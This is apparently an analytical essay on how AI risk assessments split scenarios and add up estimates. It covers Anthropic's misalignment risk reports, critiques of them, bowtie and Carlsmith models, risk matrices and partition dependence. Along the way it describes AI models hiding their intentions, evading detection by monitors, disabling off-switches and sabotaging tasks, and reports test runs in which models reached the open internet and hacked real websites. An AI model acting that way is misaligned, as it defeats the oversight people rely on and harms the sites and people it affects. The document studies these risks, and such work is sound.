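All four depend to some extent on what the company calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model can hide its intentions, finding no sign of bad ones is much weaker evidence that it has none. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Claim 1 affects most of the products, although none of them includes it as a factor.

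An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models have strong covert capabilities. If they do, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 20% and safeguards miss 90% of the harm. If they don't, the figures are 0.5% and 30%. An assessor who averages each factor separately gets about a 1.5% chance of misalignment and a 33% unmitigated share, which multiply to 0.49%. The correct figure is 1.04%, more than twice as high, because most of the chance of misalignment comes from the case where safeguards miss 90% of the harm.

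The formula gives the right answer if the assessor asks what share of the harm would go unmitigated *given that* misalignment has occurred, which in this example is 71%. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Anthropic's claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. He argues that if such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so Anthropic is unlikely to have done anything about it. Anthropic does rate mitigation as less likely for this kind of misalignment than for the other two, which partly answers the objection.

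Dependence also weakens Anthropic's argument that it would catch a misbehaving model in time. The company reasons that a model would have to make many attempts, many of them visible to monitors, and that monitors would catch at least one and staff would then respond. If each of ten attempts has a 20% chance of detection and the chances are independent, the probability of catching at least one is 89%. But if there is a 20% chance that the monitors can recognize this sort of behavior, and they otherwise miss it every time, the probability is still 20% after ten attempts.

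Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the company missed many chances to notice a problem. Models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review that followed events at OpenAI. The case suggests that repeated failures to notice a problem can share a single cause, though these were test runs and so don't give a detection rate for ordinary work inside Anthropic.

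Anthropic concluded that its arguments probably still supported a final rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. That is a sensible way to treat doubt about one's own model. But Anthropic made this judgement outside the decomposition, and readers can't tell which term the incidents affected.

Mowshowitz also spotted that Anthropic rates the engineered part as "low", and a total that includes a "low" part can't be "very low". Either the company is using "low" in two senses, or the overall rating could never have been "very low".

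### Whether eight answered pathways stand for the rest

The risk from unlisted pathways is the hardest to estimate. In April, Anthropic called its six pathways "sufficiently representative of the risks we intend this report to cover". In August, it claimed that its "threat modeling is sufficient". It argues that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could play out, that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could think of, and that for each it has a strong case that the pathway is unlikely or that safeguards would work.

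An analyst who adds up scenarios needs a complete list, or the sum will be too low. If the analyst instead treats the list as a representative sample, the missing scenarios only need to resemble the listed ones. That standard is much easier to meet and removes the temptation to pad the list, but someone has to show that the resemblance holds.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's list of eight pathways is useful and necessary, but not sufficient for the role it has in the argument. He argues that when a company lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with them, readers learn much about other dangers only if the eight were a "held out test set". In machine learning, this is data that researchers keep out of training so that they can test a model on new cases. Anthropic knew its eight pathways in advance and prepared for them, so its success with them is a poor guide to how it would do with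 a ninth.

Some of Anthropic's safeguards follow the list. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the automated monitors look for anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. They also look for deception of users, deliberate sabotage of a task, weakened security and attempts to avoid observation, any of which could expose a danger that nobody had listed. The safeguards are probably of some use against unlisted pathways, though somewhat less than against listed ones.

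Anthropic's better defense is that much of its evidence isn't about particular pathways. Evidence that a model has no dangerous goals is also evidence against its pursuing such goals by a route nobody thought of. On this view, the eight pathways are worked examples, and the general claims also apply to unlisted pathways.

The pilot report weakens that defense. In it, Anthropic wrote that its general claims gave significant reassurance about most pathways but were not "sufficient on their own", so it also analysed the most important pathways one by one. An unlisted pathway gets only the general reassurance, which was not enough by Anthropic's own standard in 2025. The general evidence may have improved since then, but the models have also become more capable. In April, Anthropic said it was giving less weight to its experience with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger.

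The reports also give much more space to the listed pathways than to everything else. The pilot report spends about 17 pages on its nine pathways and less than one on all the others. In the August report, the argument that the list is sufficient takes about two of 186 pages. Length is a crude measure, and there is less to say about dangers that nobody has described. Still, people in the fault-tree experiments gave too little weight to whatever the diagram left out, and readers who see a long list followed by a short passage on everything else seem likely to do the same.

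Mowshowitz points to recent failures at OpenAI that led up to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He regards most of what happened as incidental harm, including accidental damage to OpenAI's training process, and finds the villainy in many of Anthropic's pathways "cartoonish" by comparison. He thinks the threat model focuses too much on AI systems that intend to do damage.

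Anthropic's definitions count unintended harm if a misaligned computation causes it, but they exclude harm that begins with an honest mistake. Mowshowitz credits the AI researcher Nate Soares with an example: a model could be careless in setting up other AI agents, and those agents could turn out to be misaligned. The first model's carelessness does not meet the definition, though the agents' later behavior might. Harm that comes only from honest mistakes is in none of the three parts, including the uncovered one, because the total excludes it.

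### Ratings for whole domains

Misalignment is only one of the dangers that Anthropic assesses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), a separate document from the one on Opus 4.6, considered the company's activities as a whole and rated four domains:

| Domain | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
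| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

The executive summary doesn't rate the four together. It describes the risks as low for each, and says that with this in mind, Anthropic believes its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". This judgment about the whole company therefore rests on four separate ratings. The combined risk can't be below "low", the highest of the four ratings, but the ratings don't set an upper limit on it.

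Adding the domains would not be straightforward either, because two of them overlap by design. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of other catastrophes, for example by 50%. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe from automated research, and sabotage by today's models would raise it to 6%. If the sabotage happens, the extra two percentage points belong under both domains, because sabotage caused the increase and the catastrophe would come through automated research. An analyst adding the two domains would have to count those points only once.

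The domains have changed over time, like the pathways. The August report has three, one of which covers both chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not among them. He understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks that in practice the company needs to deal with them. Cybersecurity incidents led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment.

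METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed these assessments section by section. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for that domain. An analyst who combined the four February ratings would therefore have used at least one that an outside reviewer considered poorly supported. This isn't evidence that the risk was higher, because a rating can be right even if the argument for it is weak.

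By August, Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities, as Axios reported, so the company had less confidence in its assessment of Model 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with access to extensive non-public data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger, and they show why a count of crossed thresholds can't be used as a risk total.

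Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section with the new decomposition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Such a review can test whether the argument is coherent, but it can't independently check the evidence behind each factor.

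Anthropic also rates each domain for marginal risk, meaning what its models add to the risk that other developers' systems already pose, and for the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. Adding marginal risks across companies is especially misleading. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models, and criminals need only one of them. Each model adds almost no risk, since the criminals could use the other, so the two marginal risks sum to nearly zero however likely the attack is. The industry-wide rating avoids this problem, and a regulator adding up risk across companies would need something like it.

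Other leading developers also assess risk by domain. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set capability thresholds for separate domains such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and neither includes a method for adding up risk across domains. Concern about a single domain can be enough to change a decision. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

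OpenAI did publish an overall risk rating for GPT-4o in 2024. It scored the model in four categories and used the highest score as the overall rating. GPT-4o scored low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion, so its overall rating was medium. Taking the highest score never counts an overlap twice, and splitting a category can't raise the result. But it gives only a lower bound on the total risk, and a model that scored medium in all four categories would have received the same rating.

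## Quantitative AI risk models and registers that compute a total

Anthropic's reports give their conclusions in words, but other assessors have published methods that produce numbers or scores. A quick way to test any such method is to split one scenario into two and check whether the total changes.

### A sum over six threats

A preprint posted in June 2026 estimates the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its median is 12.8%, about one in eight, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The model is a bowtie diagram, which puts the top event in the middle, the threats that could cause it on the left and the consequences on the right. Between each threat and the top event stand barriers, such as safety audits or limits on computing power, and each barrier has some probability of failing when needed. The calculation for each threat is

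path probability = base probability of the threat × failure probabilities of all its barriers

and the probability of the top event is the sum of the six paths. The central estimates are:

| Threat | Base probability | All barriers fail | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | 11.0% | 2.0% |
| AI hides its real goals until it can act on them | 20% | 13.5% | 2.7% |
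| AI's values become impossible to correct | 12% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off-switch | 14% | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| People misuse AI as a weapon | 10% | 24.8% | 2.5% |
| Sum (before rounding) | 89% | | 12.4% |

The published median is slightly higher than 12.4% because the simulation draws each input from a range, and several ranges extend further up than down.

Assessors could split the third threat in two, according to whether the AI starts hiding its goals before or after its release. If they give each half 10%, the total stays at 12.4%. If they give each half 14%, it rises to 13.5%. If they keep 20% for each, it reaches 15.1%, which is above the published 90% interval.

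Using 20% twice is a realistic mistake, given how the inputs were chosen. The preprint's appendix marks many of them as inferred from sources that give no such number. The 18% for power-seeking, for instance, rests partly on a survey in which the median expert put the risk of extinction at 5%. A source that loosely supports 20% for the whole threat would support 20% for half of it about as well. The preprint also presents its total as consistent with expert estimates, but its inputs come from some of the same experts, so the agreement is weak evidence.

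The preprint treats the threats as mutually exclusive, so their base probabilities can't sum to more than 100%. Using 20% twice would bring the sum to 109%. The published ranges already allow a sum above 100%, since their upper ends add up to 128%.

The threats don't look mutually exclusive either. An AI that gathers resources and then disables its off-switch belongs in two rows. The total would be 2.7%, the probability of the most likely path, if the six paths overlapped as much as possible, and 11.8% if they were independent. Some barriers also appear under several threats. Entering each shared barrier once, and treating everything else as independent, gives 11.4%, so the sharing makes little difference here.

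The model also treats the barriers within each path as independent, which could cause a larger error. If a path's weaker barriers always failed whenever its strongest one did, the six paths would sum to 37.7%.

The method also makes the interval narrower. Each simulation run draws every input separately, so a high draw for one threat tends to cancel a low draw for another. In the preprint, setting all six base probabilities to the low ends of their ranges gives a total of 8.2%, and setting them all to the high ends gives 17.9%. Splitting a threat into two separately drawn halves would narrow the interval further, so a longer list can make an estimate look more certain as well as raise it.

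### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that different people write the scenarios and estimate the probabilities. One team writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate how often each would occur and how much damage it would do. The inspiration is a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from imagined terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium over Atlanta.

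The expected loss per year is the sum over all the catastrophes:

expected loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + … + λₙξₙ

where λ is how often a catastrophe happens per year and ξ is the average loss when it does. Carpenter and colleagues develop the mathematics but don't apply it to AI, so there is no headline number. They do state that the events must be disjoint before anyone adds them up.

Dividing a catastrophe into several stories leaves this sum unchanged if the underwriters divide its frequency too, but it is hard to tell which events each story represents. A radioactive bomb at one street corner in Atlanta at 11:00 on a particular Tuesday has a probability of practically zero, so a sensible underwriter might price the story as an example of radioactive bombs in American cities. Suppose such attacks happen once in 1,000 years and cost $10 billion each, for an expected loss of $10 million a year.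 If the storytellers add a second story set in Dallas, and the underwriters price it the same way, the total doubles to $20 million a year although the threat has not changed.

Formulas differ in how they treat repeated scenarios within one category of risk. One adds the estimates from every round of scenario generation, so the total grows with the number of scenarios. Another divides the same sum by the number of rounds, so more scenarios about bombs don't distort the total, but splitting "bombs" into two categories still can.

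Keeping the two teams apart should help in one respect, since an underwriter has less reason than the scenario's author to believe a frightening story. Carpenter and colleagues show that this separation improves the estimate if underwriters correct their frequencies enough as the imagined losses get larger. But the underwriters still estimate the frequency of one story at a time, like the physicians whose separate estimates for one patient summed to 164%. The model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, so it does not account for a consistent tendency to overestimate.

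Carpenter and colleagues also prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate about catastrophes will estimate a lower expected loss than one who does. They call the lower figure an underestimate, but they measure it against the speculators' estimate rather than the true risk. The lower figure would be an improvement if the speculators' estimate were too high.

### Detailed scenarios without a grand total

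SaferAI, the research group behind *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, does quantify scenarios but declines to add them into a total. Its method has been tried mostly on cyberattacks, for which it estimates

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

Classifying attacks by attacker, target and technique gave 560 possible combinations, far too many to model, so the team used historical data and advice from cybersecurity experts to choose a small set it considered representative. It wanted a total to compare with a company's risk limit, but found that credible estimates needed so much detail that it had to give up broad coverage.

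Even if a model doesn't compute a total, splitting a scenario can distort the one a reader gets by adding the results. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack small firms ten times a year, with a 5% success rate and $1 million of damage per success. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If someone splits the scenario into hospitals and other firms, each group's ten attempts should be divided between the two. An expert who enters 100 groups and ten attempts for each will double the expected damage to $100 million.

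SaferAI suggests comparing one scenario with a limit set for a whole category by scaling the limit according to how the scenario relates to the category. For example, a scenario that represents a tenth of the expected damage might get a tenth of the limit. Splitting that scenario into two equal halves doesn't change their combined limit, as long as each half gets a twentieth.

Dividing a step within a scenario can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose experts put the chance of breaking into a company's network at 40%, and the team replaces that step with two routes, a phishing email and a flaw in outdated software. If the experts give each route 30%, the chance that at least one works is 51%, assuming independence. If they give phishing 25% and the software flaw 10%, it is 32.5%, because the original 40% also covered stolen laptops, bribed employees and anything else they had in mind. A "leak"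 term can represent such unlisted routes, but SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity. It advises leaving a step whole when choosing the parts would add more error than letting experts consider every route at once. This is typically the case when data exist on how often the step succeeds but not on how it succeeds.

SaferAI's model handles uncertainty better than the bowtie model in one respect. It takes all the inputs for each simulation run from a single expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together instead of being offset by an optimist's low ones.

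To test whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs, the team also falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and small errors are harder to notice than obvious ones. He might well have accepted twelve estimates that were each slightly too high.

### Reporting the highest risk

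*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest risk level that any scenario reaches as its headline result, instead of adding the scenarios' risks together. Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a tenfold range of odds. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. The method takes the highest level because an average would let minor scenarios hide a serious one.

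Under this rule, splitting a scenario can lower the result. A scenario that would kill at least 40,000 people and has a one in 60 chance of happening gets a risk level of 7. If it is split into two scenarios that each have a one in 120 chance, both fall into the next lower likelihood band and get a 6. The overall result then drops from 7 to 6 if no other scenario scores above 6. Splitting has no effect in some parts of the table. For example, the top two likelihood bands both give a 9 for the worst catastrophes, which would kill at least 500 million people.

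As with OpenAI's rating of GPT-4o, the maximum can also miss moderate risks that add up. If thirty mutually exclusive scenarios of the same severity each had a one in 120 chance of happening, their combined chance would be 25%. A single scenario with that chance would score 8, but the headline result for the thirty would be 6. Wisakanto and colleagues also publish the number of scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, so an attentive reader could notice the thirty scenarios.

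Longer lists can also raise the maximum through estimation errors. Suppose ten scenarios all belong at level 5, and assessors have a 10% chance of rating each one too high. The chance that at least one is rated too high, and so sets the headline result, is 65%. Under the framework, teams that still disagree after discussion use the highest estimate to avoid underestimating risk, which adds to the effect.

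### Scores in risk registers

Wisakanto and colleagues use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity that is also common in risk registers. Many registers number both scales from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank hazards but don't measure the distance between them. A hazard scored 4 for likelihood may be ten times as likely as one scored 3, but at the same severity its product is only a third higher.

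Suppose a likelihood score of 3 means a chance of 0.1% to 1%, and a 4 means 1% to 10%. A hazard with a 1.5% chance and the maximum severity of 5 scores 4 × 5 = 20. If it is divided into three mutually exclusive hazards at 0.5% each, each scores 3 × 5 = 15, so the sum of the scores rises from 20 to 45. If the company reports to its board only hazards that score 16 or more, it would report the original hazard but none of the three.

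Averaging the scores gives a company a reason to split its minor hazards. A register with one hazard at 20 and another at 4 has an average of 12. Dividing the minor hazard into four rows that score 2 each brings the average down to 5.6, even though the serious hazard hasn't changed.

A company can avoid the reporting problem by grouping the rows that lead to the same harm and estimating their combined probability before comparing the group with the reporting threshold. Grouping is harder when the rows overlap, as they often do in AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries.

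Even a register with no splits or overlaps can rank hazards wrongly. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose a severity of 3 covers losses from $100 million to $1 billion. A 0.9% chance of losing $900 million scores 9, with an expected loss of $8.1 million. A 1.1% chance of losing $110 million scores 12, although its expected loss is only about $1.2 million. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%).

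He also found that matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more frequent hazards are the less severe ones. AI registers are likely to have that pattern, with hazards ranging from bad advice that chatbots give every day to catastrophes that have never happened.

The bowtie preprint gives six consequences of losing control a severity from 7 to 10, multiplies each severity by the consequence's probability and sums the results to get an "expected severity" of 1.85. Every term in that sum already includes the 12.8% chance of losing control, but the preprint interprets the total as the average severity if control is lost, on a scale of 1 to 10. That reading suggests that safeguards would catch most of the harm. Without the 12.8% factor, the central estimates sum to about 14, which is off the scale.

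The sum can pass 10 because one loss of control can have several consequences, each with its own score. The number of rows affects the sum here too. One row combines human marginalization, disempowerment and extinction. Giving each its own row, with the same severity and safeguards, would raise the expected severity by about a third.

### Long chains that make a risk look small

Splitting has the opposite effect when every part must happen. The probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. If an assessor sets every step's probability 10% below its true value, the estimate for a six-step chain is 53% of the true probability, and the estimate for a twelve-step chain is 28%.

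The best-known chain of this kind in AI is in Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, a philosopher, divided the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six conditions:

| Condition, given all those above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
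| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| Product | about 5% |

Small changes to the figures can have a large combined effect. If the first five were each ten percentage points higher and the last were 100%, the product would be 12.7%.

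Dividing a condition can also lower the product. An assessor could split the fourth condition into whether unsafe systems meet a situation in which they would seek power and whether they then cause enormous damage. The total stays the same only if the two probabilities multiply to 65%, which means about 81% each if they are equal. If the assessor thinks 70% sounds reasonable for both, the product is 49%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 5.1% to 3.9%.

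Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of catastrophe, calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people who list many stages tend to avoid assigning very high probabilities, forget to adjust later probabilities on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, and overlook other routes to the same result. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. At 50% each, they gave Trump a chance of about 2%. Trump's nomination doesn't prove the forecast wrong, but the stages were clearly related, because a candidate who has survived five of them is probably stronger than he first appeared.

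Forgetting this can have a large effect. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages, and any other candidate has a 45% chance. Before the race starts, the chance of surviving any given stage is 49.5%. Raising that to the sixth power gives 1.5%, but the correct chance of surviving all six stages is 6.1%.

The steps in an AI scenario can also be correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with skills useful for writing malicious software probably also has skills useful for evading detection. If the first step of an attack succeeds because the model is unexpectedly capable, the later steps become more likely to succeed too. They report that most current risk models assume independence, partly because modeling dependence is so laborious (ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be correlated).

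Carlsmith's defenders can reply that he explicitly made each probability conditional on the earlier ones, and that two of his six figures are 80% or higher, so he was not avoiding high numbers. They can also argue that splitting a scenario into steps sometimes corrects overestimates. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people sometimes judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, even though it can't be. Someone who finds a story of AI takeover convincing as a whole may reasonably become more doubtful after seeing how many things it requires.

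The charge of fallacy is also too easy to make, since it applies to any low estimate reached by multiplying probabilities. A critic should be able to say which condition's probability is too low and why, or name a route to catastrophe that avoids one of the conditions. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, closer to what his critics expected, but that doesn't show that the number of stages made the first figure lower.

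SaferAI has two rules for avoiding unnecessary steps. It leaves out any step that an attack could succeed without, and any step that could fail only in ways an earlier step already covers. Without the second rule, an assessor might lower the probability once because security staff could notice the break-in, and again because the same staff could notice the data leaving.

Both kinds of splitting can occur in one model. Dividing a threat in the bowtie raised the bowtie's total from 12.4% to 15.1% when both halves kept the original probability. One barrier against an AI that disables its off-switch is a set of redundant kill switches, with a 60% chance of failing. If an assessor lists that barrier as two, both of which must fail, and gives each the same 60%, the total falls to 11.6%.

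## Rescaling scenario estimates to a fixed total

When the estimates on a list add up to too much, an assessor can normalize them by scaling them all down by the same factor. This takes a few minutes and needs no new interviews, but someone has to decide what the total should be.

### Shares and totals

When exactly one of the outcomes on a list must happen, their probabilities must sum to 100%. The physicians in Tel Aviv judged four such outcomes for their heart patient, but their estimates summed to 164%. Dividing each estimate by 1.64 changes 14%, 26%, 55% and 69% to 8.5%, 15.9%, 33.5% and 42.1%.

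The chances of four kinds of cyberattack needn't sum to 100%, or to any other particular number, because there may be no attack. Assessors could add "no attack" as a fifth line, and the list should then sum to 100%. But if they put "no attack" at 98%, the five lines of the running example sum to 100.8%, and dividing each by 1.008 lowers the total risk only from 2.8% to 2.78%. Nearly all of the reduction is in the "no attack" estimate, which nobody suspected of being inflated.

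To correct hazard estimates, the assessor therefore needs an anchor, meaning an estimate of the total risk that doesn't come from adding up the list. The rule is then

new estimate = old estimate × anchor / sum of old estimates.

A standard discount, such as dividing every sum by 1.2, can't replace the anchor, because the excess varies too much. In Koehler (1998), *Probability Judgment in Three-category Classification Learning*, people learned from 240 simulated patients which symptoms went with which of three flu strains, then estimated the percentage of patients with given symptoms who had each strain. The three estimates summed to 120% on average. The average was 128% when the symptoms pointed to more than one strain and 107% when they didn't. For one symptom on its own it was 93%, which dividing by 1.2 would have moved further from 100%.

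Scaling to an anchor also assumes that the scenarios are mutually exclusive. In the earlier example of eight attacks with one cause, each attack had a 0.6% chance and the true total was 1.9%. Scaling the eight estimates to add up to 1.9% would reduce each to about 0.24%, even though the original estimates were correct. An assessor with overlapping scenarios has to correct for the overlap before scaling, or redefine each scenario as the case where its attack comes first.

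### Where an anchor could come from

The simplest source for the total is a direct question about the whole, like the one that gave 2% in the running example. The question's wording can change the answer a lot. *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice* (Fox, Bardolet and Lieb, 2005) describes an experiment in which Chicago undergraduates judged the chance that Sunday would be the hottest day of the following week. The median answer was 30% when the question was whether Sunday would be hotter than any other day, and 15% when it was whether the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday. The first wording brings to mind two possibilities, that Sunday will or won't be the hottest, while the second brings to mind seven, one for each day.

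The question "Will there be a billion-dollar attack?" also suggests two possibilities, and even a slight pull toward 50% matters when the risk is small. If an answer is a weighted average, with 99% of the weight on the assessor's real opinion and 1% on an even split, an opinion of about 1.5% becomes an answer of 2%.

A base rate avoids some of these problems. Suppose billion-dollar cyberattacks had happened in two of the past 20 years, and the assessors think there is a 20% chance that the next attacker would use the new model. The anchor would then be 10% × 20%, or 2%. But two events in 20 years are compatible with a true yearly rate from about 1% to 32%, so the anchor could be anything from 0.2% to 6%. The past rate also leaves out any attacks that only the new model makes possible, which are a large part of what a safety case is about.

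If every scenario depends on a common cause, as the eight attacks did, the probability of that cause can serve as a ceiling on their total. An assessor should use a ceiling only to lower a sum that exceeds it. Scaling a sum of 1.2% up to a ceiling of 2% would assume that the cause always leads to disaster.

### The running example at 2%

Fixing the total at 2% gives these results, with the eight scenarios regrouped into the original four:

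| Who causes the first attack | Four scenarios, as estimated | Four, normalized | Eight scenarios, as estimated | Eight, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1.0% | 0.71% | 1.5% | 0.81% |
| State-backed group | 0.8% | 0.57% | 1.2% | 0.65% |
| Any other person | 0.6% | 0.43% | 0.6% | 0.32% |
| The model, on nobody's instruction | 0.4% | 0.29% | 0.4% | 0.22% |
| Sum | 2.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 2.0% |

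The total no longer depends on the list, so a company with a 3% limit would make the same decision with either list. The individual estimates still change. With the longer list, estimates for criminal and state-backed groups, which the assessors split by sector, are about 14% higher, while those for the two unsplit scenarios are 24% lower.

Normalization makes the longer list worse in one respect, because it spreads the distortion from the lines the assessors split to the others. Before normalization, they gave "any other person" 0.6% and the model acting alone 0.4%, the same as on the shorter list.

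This could misdirect safety work. If the company divides $10 million in proportion to the estimates, the two unsplit scenarios get $3.6 million with the shorter list and $2.7 million with the longer one. Funding for research on models that act on their own would fall by a quarter because a colleague wanted more detail about hospitals and banks.

### Partition dependence

Normalization multiplies every scenario's estimate by the same number, so it doesn't change their relative sizes. It therefore can't undo partition dependence, which changes those relative sizes by pulling the estimates toward equal shares.

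In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, Fox and Clemen tested this on members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom elicit probabilities for a living. The members gave a probability to each of five ranges for the society's size in five years. Half of them were given four ranges at or below 1,000 members and one above, while the other half were given one range at or below 1,000 and four above. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb report that the median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second.

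Fox and Clemen also asked business students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. Each student saw four ranges for each index. For one index, "4,000 or below" was a single range, and for the other it was divided into three. The last digit of the student's phone number determined which index got which set of ranges.

| Index | Students' median knowledge, out of 10 | "4,000 or below" as one range | The same, as three ranges |
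|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 7 | 25% | 50% |
| Jakarta | 0 | 25% | 75% |

The median answers for Jakarta are exactly what someone would give by assigning each range 25%. The students knew more about the NASDAQ, and the number of ranges affected their answer less there, but still doubled it.

Normalizing answers that already sum to 100% changes nothing, so the gap between 12% and 27% remains. The same is true of a fault tree that divides 100 delays among its branches.

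Forgetting can't explain all of this, since nobody overlooks the numbers above 1,000. Fox and Clemen also asked people which business school would next top a magazine's ranking. People gave four well-known rivals to Wharton a higher combined probability when each had its own line, but naming the four inside a single option didn't make that option seem more likely. This agrees with the fault-tree experiments, in which splitting a branch mattered more than adding detail to it.

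The effect also persists when people bet money. The Journalist's Resource describes an experiment in which people traded bets on the temperature in Muenster, Germany. The final prices implied a 35.4% chance of 20 to 23.9 degrees Celsius and a 49.6% chance of more than that, for a total of 85%. The price of a single bet on anything above 20 degrees implied a 70.7% chance. The gaps were larger for bets on sports and finance.

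### Subtracting the pull toward equal shares

If the pull is regular enough, an analyst can estimate it and take it out. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judged probability as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. In its simplest form,

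reported share = (1 − a) × underlying share + a / n,

where n is the number of categories and a is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (equal shares and nothing else).

Two lists that cover the same cases are enough to estimate a. In the question about the society's size, the equal share for "more than 1,000" rose from one range in five to four in five, or 60 percentage points, and the median answer rose by 15 points, so a is about 25%. The same calculation gives 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for Jakarta. These figures are rough, since different people answered the two versions. The method fails when a is 100%, because the answers then contain no trace of an underlying opinion. For estimates of AI catastrophes, a may well be closer to the Jakarta figure than to the NASDAQ one.

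In the running example, the longer list raised the combined share of criminal and state-backed groups from 64.3% to 73%, an increase of 8.7 points. Their equal share rose 25 points, from 50% (two of four lines) to 75% (six of eight), so a is 8.7 / 25, or about 35%. The analyst subtracts 35% of each scenario's equal share from its estimated share and divides the result by 65%. On the shorter list, criminal groups have 35.7% of the risk and an equal share of 25%, which gives an underlying share of 41%, or a risk of 0.83% when the total risk is 2%.

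| Who causes the first attack | From the four scenarios | From the eight scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 0.83% | 0.84% |
| State-backed group | 0.61% | 0.59% |
| Any other person | 0.39% | 0.36% |
| The model, on nobody's instruction | 0.17% | 0.20% |

The two lists now almost agree. The estimate for the model acting alone is lower than on either normalized list, because equal shares had inflated the least likely scenario on both. The correction is therefore more than a compromise between the lists, though the numbers are invented and aren't evidence that real assessors would behave so neatly.

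An analyst can also cancel the pull by subtraction, without estimating a. Suppose an attack has happened, a is 30%, and the underlying shares are 40% for criminals, 30% for a state, 20% for any other person and 10% for the model. The assessors answer separate yes-or-no questions, so each answer includes the same 15 points of pull (30% of an even 50%). They give 43% for criminals and 64% for "criminals or a state". Subtracting the first answer from the second cancels the pull and leaves 21 points for a state. Similar subtractions give 28 points for criminals, 14 for any other person and 7 for the model. The four differences sum to 70, and normalizing them to 100% recovers the underlying shares exactly. Clemen and Ulu propose a method based on a related property, which they call interior additivity, and report preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence.

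Both corrections assume that the pull is equally strong throughout, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, fitted a similar model to existing data from an experiment on coin flips. Assuming a single strength fitted the data better overall than assuming no pull, but worse for some partitions. He concludes that the strength probably depends on the partition, perhaps because people are more confident about some divisions than others. For example, someone might be sure that an index will finish below 7,000 but much less sure how far below.

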